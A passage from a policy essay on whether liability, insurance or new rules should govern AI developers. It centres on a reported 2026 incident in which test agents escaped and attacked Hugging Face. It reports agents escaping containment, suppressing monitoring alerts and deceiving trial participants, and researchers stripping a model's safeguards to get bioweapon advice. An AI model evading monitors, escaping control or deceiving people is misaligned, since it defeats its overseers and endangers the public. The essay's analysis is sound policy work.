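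Developers may also avoid paying because nobody sues. Some harms could leave no one to bring a case, and in others the victim may not know whom to sue. The Air Canada customer had kept a screenshot and knew whose chatbot had misled him, but someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam may never find out which model wrote it. Even if they did, the developer could argue that the criminal caused the loss. Open models make it even harder to hold developers liable. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but after the researchers spent roughly $200 on removing its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. If a terrorist did the same, a court would have to decide whether Meta was to blame for releasing a model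 that was so easy to alter.

Attorneys general fill part of this gap. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls the suit the first such case by a state. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults.

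Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only on accidents that happen, whereas inspectors have to visit careful firms too. If only a few models ever do serious damage, inspecting hundreds would be wasteful. Lawsuits are still expensive, though, and can last many years. In 2000 a Californian county sued paint manufacturers over lead in old houses, and the last of them settled in 2019.

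Others object that developers could face too much liability. Snover (2026), in *Steelmanning AI Policy with the AI Rosetta Stone*, argues that courts are good at measuring one person's loss but bad at weighing it against what everyone else gained from the product. A developer whose model prevents 1,000 deaths and causes ten may have to pay for the ten deaths while receiving little for those it prevented. A law that makes firms pay for all the harm they do, but not for failing to help, could therefore keep a valuable product off the market.

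Shavell concluded that society often does best with both liability and regulation, since neither is perfect on all four counts. Liability looks clearly better when an airline's chatbot invents a refund, because the victim is easy to identify and the airline can afford to pay. If an attack shuts down hospitals in several countries, a firm's limited ability to pay and the difficulty of proving who did it matter far more than the cost of inspectors.

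### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make developers liable for risks of harm too large for them to pay for. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that when a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, courts should award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part because too few have volunteered. A court can compensate those who fall ill, but the deception also shows that the developer deployed a system it couldn't control, which might have done something far worse.

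Suppose a careless way of testing agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a firm worth $100 billion would count only $10 million of it, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. If a court charged the firm about $10 billion for each minor accident, the firm would expect to pay $1 billion, the full expected cost of the disaster. It could afford that bill, and it would have to pay before any catastrophe.

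This is an ingenious answer to Shavell's second factor, but American courts would have trouble using it. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would need to change the law. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident did $5 million of damage, that would limit the punitive damages to less than $50 million instead of $10 billion. Weil can cite a 1993 case in which the court allowed $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 the court ruled that juries can't punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

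The calculation also requires estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. If one expert witness says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the awards based on their estimates would differ by a factor of 100. A developer that expected to pay $10 billion for a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide it. OpenAI published a great deal about the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have published much less under Weil's rule, unless the law also reduced damages for companies that reported their own accidents.

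Weil would also require developers to carry insurance against the harm their models could do, so a company that couldn't buy enough insurance couldn't deploy its model. Private insurers, rather than officials, would decide which precautions are good enough. But the requirement is still a new rule, so someone who opposes all new AI rules can't accept it.

### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurance can make firms more careful even without compulsion. Suppose a company that uses AI agents has a 1% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim. An insurer has to charge it at least $500,000 to break even. If a safety audit would halve the chance of a claim, the insurer can cut the premium by $250,000, and the audit is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

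Insurers have a history of checking customers' safety or requiring precautions. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, inspected the boilers it insured. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, insurers that covered cyberattacks began requiring customers to use a second login step, such as a code from a phone.

Insurers have partly been backing away from covering AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Berkley had drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI by the customer. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A general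 liability policy with such a clause may not pay if the business's chatbot defames someone.

Other insurers see AI as an opportunity. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell a policy that covers businesses when their AI tools underperform. It could pay legal costs and damages if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that had been 85% accurate from the start, so customers have to know how well their system performs before they buy the policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and outside audits, which is close to what defenders of the market predicted.

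These policies mostly protect companies that use AI against fairly ordinary mistakes. AI developers have found it harder to get cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, five times the $300 million figure. Insurance of $300 million would cover 0.06% of $500 billion of harm.

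Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because one model's failure could cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $5 million. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $500 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. But if all 10,000 use the same model and the 1% risk is that it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $50 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $50 billion bill. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry lacked the capacity to cover AI developers.

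Exclusions should also make a company take more care, because it has to pay for its own mistakes when it has no cover, but this works only if the company can pay. The disasters that insurers are least willing to cover would bankrupt the developer, so insurance does little to fix the problem of limited assets.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California began the best test so far of existing law on 16 November 2026, when it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. The state relies on two old, general bodies of law: its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets officials act against interference with rights the whole community shares.

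The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack and behave unpredictably, yet removed safeguards during experiments and tested the models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it had meanwhile assured the public that it kept its tests under strict control. The complaint describes similar intrusions elsewhere, including into foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

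OpenAI says it takes misaligned behaviour seriously and has published detailed and independent reports. Its spokesman said the suit seems to single out one company for a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). By early December, no court had ruled on the claims.

This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of existing law. The prototype behind the attack wasn't on sale, but California still found laws to use. It opened an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, much faster than it could have passed a new statute. The state may lose, because public nuisance cases usually involve something like a polluted river, and a judge might decide that a company's risky experiments are too different.

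The penalties might also be too small to deter anyone. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a judge counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $400,000. Judges can count far more violations when a company has misled many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading material about surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but profit from a failed test is hard to identify.

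The court orders that California wants may matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to contain its agents better and stop the practices the state considers dangerous. That would be a rule about how to test AI models, but a judge with no special knowledge of AI would write it, and it would apply to only one company. If the same precautions make sense for every lab, it seems odd to impose them only on the one California sued.

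The case also shows how much courts depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, Xinhua reports. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Some of the attorney general's evidence comes from reports OpenAI chose to publish, including an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other labs may conclude that they should publish less. Adding a legal duty to report incidents, like California's, makes existing law work better. It reduces the temptation to stay silent, because silence becomes risky too, and it gives the state a clearer breach to sue over.

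### If Washington overrides the states

Most American liability law is state law, so Congress could weaken it by overriding the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had also asked whether it could override state AI laws, and 24 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

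How much this matters for lawsuits depends on what a federal law would override. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that general legal principles should apply, and that AI-specific liability laws like those in Colorado and New York City deter people from using AI and favour big companies. A federal law that overrode only those AI-specific laws would leave Chisholm's approach intact, but one that also stopped state courts from hearing negligence claims against developers would remove most of it.

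The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supports a federal moratorium partly because he doubts that state judges have the expertise to apply liability consistently and thinks small developers would struggle with 50 versions of the law. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that he understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Frazier's worry about expertise is fair, but it also counts against relying on courts instead of new rules.

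Federal safety rules can have the same effect as a moratorium if Congress writes them carelessly. Charles Riegel was badly injured when a catheter burst during heart surgery. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't sue the manufacturer under state law because federal regulators had approved the device. An AI law with similar wording could prevent victims from suing and leave them to rely on the regulator's judgment. Sacks has campaigned for a single federal standard in place of state AI laws, so if he wants courts to hold developers responsible, he needs that standard to allow ordinary lawsuits.

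## Would new rules do better than an imperfect market?

Even if the market exposes other people to large risks, a regulator might handle those risks worse. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz complained that critics who found a fault in a real market tended to compare that market with an ideal government. He called this the "nirvana" approach.

John Cochrane's test for regulation is meant to avoid that mistake. He said on the Cato Institute podcast that anyone who wants a rule should document a market failure, show how the rule could fix it, and think about how the rule might fail. He presumes that markets work, so he puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the rule.

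Cochrane thinks the economists who signed the July statement did not complete the first step, which is to show a market failure. The attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of OpenAI's test, arguably shows one, but the damage was small. The much larger failure, in which a developer launches early because others would bear most of the losses from a $550 billion disaster, is still a prediction.

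Suppose a rule would halve that developer's 1% chance of causing the disaster, saving $2.75 billion on average. If there is only a 40% chance that officials will write and enforce the rule well, the expected saving falls to $1.1 billion, and the rule is worth having if paperwork, delay and side effects cost less than that. So a rule that will probably fail can still be worth making when the possible harm is huge. Critics of regulation give three main reasons for thinking that its supporters underestimate the costs.

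### What regulators don't know

Friedrich Hayek gave the first reason in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. When a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. No planner could collect everything those buyers and sellers know. Amodei, who wants binding rules, accepts the point. He writes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs, which makes regulation both ineffective and burdensome.

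An AI regulator would need to know what dangerous things each model can do and how much a month's delay would hurt the people waiting for it. The developer knows more than the regulator about the model's dangers, and nobody knows much about the effects of delay. According to a summary by aritang, the economist Roland Fryer argues in *WSJ Opinion* that current AI rules produce uniform paperwork that doesn't reveal which firms are risky. He also argues that an Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in hiring has led firms to scrap algorithms that judged applicants better than people did, to avoid the legal risk.

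*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) starts from the limits of forecasting and, like Chisholm, prefers general law and judges to new statutes. But Hayek's argument that prices carry information regulators lack is weaker for externalities. The price of tin is informative because everyone who wants tin bids for it, whereas a hospital that someone else's AI model might hack doesn't pay the developer to be careful. Regulators would lack knowledge of that risk, but market prices don't reflect it either.

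### Who gets to write the rules

The second reason is regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule would bring three firms $100 million each and cost 300 million people a dollar each. The firms will hire lobbyists to support it, but hardly anyone else will write a letter opposing it to save a dollar.

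Regulatory capture doesn't require corruption, but it sometimes involves a lot of it. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling. A federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

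That agency was too lenient. Huang and LeCun mostly fear strict rules that large AI developers want because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Cochrane suggests developers want this protection because a company that has put $100 billion into a model with a useful life of perhaps months badly needs to stop others from building on its ideas. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It might have done so because it had learned from the attack or because it wanted protection from competitors.

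So far the laws look more lenient than exclusionary. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that match existing industry practice had passed. Most proposals also exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending thresholds would exempt start-ups but cover any rival big enough to threaten Anthropic.

Cochrane also fears censorship. Chatbots pass on knowledge, so an official with the power to approve models could hold one back until it gave the government's preferred answers. He expects a regulator to start by asking a new model who really won the 2020 election. Anthropic tries to guard against this by proposing that the power to block models cover only four kinds of catastrophic risk. Its suggested safeguards include letting the agency act only on specified violations, such as a missing or biased evaluation, and perhaps requiring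 it to persuade a court first. These limits would make it harder to censor a chatbot, but an official who disliked a company could still judge its evaluations unusually strictly.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. In forty years it let no new company into the main long-distance business. It had no power over flights within California, and in the 1970s a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as one for a similar distance between eastern states. Congress began to deregulate fares and routes in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

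In the essay that Sooran quotes, Cochrane cites airline deregulation as evidence that the old warnings about harm to consumers and safety were wrong. The limits on airline competition did last too long, but their removal is a poor argument against safety rules. Congress kept the safety inspectors when it removed those limits, and flying continued to get safer.

Nuclear power is a harder case for supporters of regulation. Cochrane says governments regulated it to death in the 1970s over fears of small doses of radiation. The alternative was often coal, which kills people through air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen of NASA estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths, so building more reactors would probably have saved lives as well as money.

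People disagree about how much of this was the regulators' fault. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. They had stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules and bad management each caused some of those expenses. South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, reported falling construction costs for decades.

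### What Europe's privacy law cost

Economists have better measurements for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Since May 2018 it has applied to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including small ones.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they calculated that users' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run. The loss is large because nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches also prevents some successful ones.

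The main difficulty is that the law left no unaffected group of apps for comparison. Most developers offer their apps worldwide, so it affected Americans and Indians too. Google was also getting stricter for its own reasons, and said that in 2018 it had rejected over 55% more submissions than the year before. Many of the apps that vanished probably had few users, and some may have left because they couldn't justify the data they collected, an outcome the law was meant to produce. The estimate of users' losses doesn't count the value of privacy.

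In a 2018 working paper on venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology firms in the EU with those in the United States before and after the law took effect. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

European investment can grow and still fall relative to American investment. If European deals rose by 5% while American ones rose by 27%, this method would also show a loss of about 17%. It also double-counts any deal that moves from Berlin to Boston, because the European count falls and the American one rises. The paper covered only the law's first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly governments would enforce it.

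The law also seems to have helped the companies many people expected it to restrain. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, which largely benefited Google and Facebook. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising.

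This is good evidence that a broad technology law can reduce market entry and favour big firms even when those firms didn't write it. The evidence applies much better to the AI Act's rules on uses such as hiring, which affect many ordinary businesses, than to a law for the dozen or so companies able to train the largest models.

### Robotaxis with permits

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, shows that a new technology can grow under a licensing system. California requires separate permits for testing driverless cars with a person at the wheel, testing them without one and offering them to the public. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week across the country. Its analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash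 far less than humans* (November 2026).

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them before it had a fix, according to Carscoops.

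The state acted on a specific fault before anyone was injured, and it restricted only the roads where the fault had appeared. Cochrane could argue that if Waymo's figures are right, each passenger who switches to a human driver is now at greater risk. That depends on how safely the cars drive on freeways near roadworks, since cars with a low average crash rate can still be very dangerous in one particular situation.

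The permits may not be the reason the cars are safe. Waymo began its public service in Arizona, which regulates driverless cars lightly, and the company has strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. The power to withdraw a permit mattered more with Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal officials a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

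Robotaxis are unusually easy to regulate because their failures happen in public and officials can count crashes per mile. They are also the sort of product Huang thinks governments should regulate. Nobody has a comparable measure for a general AI model, and its developer may be the only one who knows that something went wrong.

### What OpenAI had to report

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the laws that require developers to report incidents. California officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under the state's definition, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and other harm generally counts only if it is part of a catastrophe, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can count without any injury,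 but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

| Law or proposal | What developers must report | Deadline | Did it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's transparency act | Catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | Yes, according to Herbosch |
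| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Much the same as California's act, plus any theft of model weights | 15 days | Doubtful |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Included models acting without a user's request, if this clearly raised the risk of catastrophe | 72 hours | Arguably |

OpenAI did notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable there but that future incidents may not be. A European Commission spokesman later confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the company was in contact with the EU's AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. New York's similar duties had not yet begun.

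Even a report to the EU doesn't trigger an independent investigation. GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent research and disclosures by AI firms, attacked companies and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies decide how, when and what to report.

These gaps partly support both sides. Legislators failed to anticipate the first big incident, as Hayek would have expected. But they could have anticipated it, because their 2024 bill, SB 1047, described a model acting on its own. California replaced that definition with a narrower one, partly because the industry had objected so strongly to the earlier bill.

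Under a lower threshold, officials would spend most of their time on trivial reports. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour across the leading labs. If an official needed one day to read and check each of 20,000 reports, the work would occupy about 90 people for a year.

American aviation avoids this problem by having government investigators examine accidents while pilots report near misses to a separate confidential system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI would let officials look for patterns without opening thousands of investigations, and labs would have less reason to hide their mistakes. California could perhaps try one. Ziosi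 (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing its law to influence other governments.

### Rules that need less knowledge

If regulators' main weakness is ignorance, a sensible law should require them to know as little as possible. Disclosure rules require the least, because developers publish their safety plans and test results, and customers, journalists and rivals look for flaws in them. But each company decides what its plan contains, and Amodei now thinks disclosure alone is too weak.

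Another option comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that get people to reveal what they know. Suppose a regulator can't tell a careful lab, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a serious accident, from a careless one with a 2% chance. It lets each lab choose between a $10 million inspection and no inspection, with a $2 billion penalty if a lab that skips the inspection has an accident. The careful lab expects to lose $2 million by skipping the inspection, so it skips it. The careless lab would expect to lose $40 million, so it chooses the inspection. This works only if labs know their own risk and can pay the penalty, and several of OpenAI's incidents suggest that labs can misjudge their risk.

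With outside audits, the regulator can judge the auditors instead of every model. But badly designed audits are nearly worthless. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. In a two-year trial with 473 plants, the researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

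Anthropic's proposal contains similar ideas. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that evaluators be paid from pooled funds. The Gujarat result is a strong reason to make those suggestions compulsory. However, AI evaluators have to guess what a model might do in situations that nobody has tested, whereas pollution auditors can measure a chimney's emissions directly.

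In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, propose that governments set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to meet them. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm but could choose which one. The firms would compete to invent cheaper and better methods of oversight, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that missed their targets. Amodei mentions this approach in his June essay as an alternative to a government agency.

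This is a clever response to Hayek because officials need to know only what result they want and whether they got it. They would find out quickly with robotaxis, but with rare disasters they might not find out until too late. Suppose the target is at most one disaster per 1,000 model launches, and a lax private regulator allows one per 100. If it oversees 50 launches in a year, there is about a 60% chance that none of them ends in disaster. Developers would also be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator, as banks did with the rating agencies that approved bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The Bova model of licensed private regulators has the same weakness unless the government can recover money from regulators that miss something.

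Tests before release require more knowledge, since somebody must choose the tests and the pass mark. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has a very good record but has come to depend on the companies it oversees. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing didn't fully explain how strongly a new flight-control system could push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would probably depend on developers even more, because they employ most of the people who understand the models.

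In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended his plan to five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists them. First, developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Second, the government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block internal training and use as well as releases. Third, evaluators would work inside every frontier lab, as Amodei had proposed in September. The fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the fifth is a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

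The first three would have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which a test before release would not have done. Amodei argues that these rules must be compulsory because one company that doesn't follow them can put everyone at risk, however careful the others are.

The speed limits differ greatly in how much officials would have to know. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model, and an inspector with access to the lab's records could check this fairly easily. At four new models a year, the waits total 56 days, though the lab can keep working with its older models. The fifth principle would require officials to measure progress across the whole industry and decide how much is too much. Hayek's objection is strongest here, because delay could do great harm and nobody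 knows the right speed.

### Why people who fear catastrophe oppose the bills

Many people who think AI could kill thousands or millions support narrow rules against such disasters in principle, but withdraw their support when a legislature writes one. Salib (2025), a law professor who is himself sceptical of most AI regulation, asks why in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He criticises three writers he admires, Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein.

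Frazier objected to New York's RAISE Act. The version then before the governor covered labs that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Frazier thought the wording was vague, the fines were the wrong size, and the state had too few resources and might find too few auditors. Salib replies that most of these objections apply to any law. He thinks it makes sense to reject a decent bill only if you can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to pass it.

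Ball and Rozenshtein prefer Congress to the states because one state's view of the right balance between risk and innovation may not represent the whole country's. This is a fair point about democracy, since California's rules affect Texans, who can't vote there. But it doesn't explain why the country should have no rules while Congress does nothing.

Ball's later position is a better answer, because it shows that he didn't oppose every bill on offer. He had opposed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for taking reasonable care against catastrophic uses of their models. But when its author returned in 2025 with the narrower transparency bill, Ball wrote that the drafters had "shown respect for technical reality" and some legislative restraint, TechCrunch reported. Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In this case, rejecting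 a bill led fairly quickly to a law that the bill's critics could accept.

But the law Ball preferred didn't require a report on the attack on Hugging Face, and the bill he opposed arguably would have. Salib was also right to doubt that state laws would soon become hard to reconcile. He expected states to copy one another, and CSIS has found that the same four measures recur in American and international legislation.

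A federal law looks more likely than it did when Salib wrote, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. If he is right, people who oppose state laws because they want a federal law still can't get one.

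## What changes if the possible harm is human extinction?

The market argument depends on people surviving the harm and responding to it. Customers stop buying the product or sue its maker, insurers tighten their terms, and other firms learn from the maker's losses. This could still happen after a $550 billion disaster, but not if an AI system killed everyone. A developer's limited assets already weaken liability for very large harms, and after extinction there would be no court to collect them.

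The only commercial pressure against extinction therefore comes from people's concern about it beforehand. Developers have a strong reason to be concerned, since they would die too, but their own lives are a tiny share of the lives they would risk. Climbers on Everest accept roughly a 1% chance of death, and hardly anyone thinks the law should stop them. A founder who accepted the same odds for a fortune and a place in history would also impose them on about eight billion other people, an expected loss of 80 million lives. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams skimp on safety even though a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

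### Disasters that leave survivors

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in about five years, and Europe's population eventually recovered. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and their descendants could live on for a very long time.

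Market self-correction requires institutions as well as survivors. Eighty million survivors of a catastrophe could learn from it, but they would probably have no working courts or insurers. A permanent loss of control over AI could be as final as extinction without killing anyone, because people can't take their business away from a system that nobody can switch off. Most of the harm AI might do is much smaller. Even an engineered epidemic that killed a million people would leave institutions able to respond, however late.

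### What a small chance is worth

People who make the expected-value case for acting on a small risk multiply the chance of a disaster by the size of the loss. American economists typically value a statistical life at about $10 million, which means that people will pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. So a rule that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about $340 billion to the 340 million people in the United States, not counting its value to foreigners and future generations. A rule that cost Americans $1 billion would be worth having if it cut the chance by at least 1 in 3.4 million.

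The benefit of a rule depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction, so a rule that doesn't reduce it has no benefit even if the risk is 10%. Critics of regulation can fairly ask why requiring a company to file a safety form would make a superhuman machine less dangerous. The calculation also leaves out what people would lose if a rule delayed useful AI, and that loss could be enormous.

### Jones's dilemma

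Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the best-known attempt to weigh the two. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a model in which AI makes consumption grow by a rate g for each year people use it, but also has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Suppose AI brings 10% growth. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6%, and AI is worth using. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and people should never switch it on.

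As people get richer, v rises because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. At a yearly risk of 1%, people should stop when v reaches 10.

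| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says he made up the risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off. Economists often use values of γ above 1, and Jones finds the implications of lower values unappealing.

In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and, if it does, faces the whole risk immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

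| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

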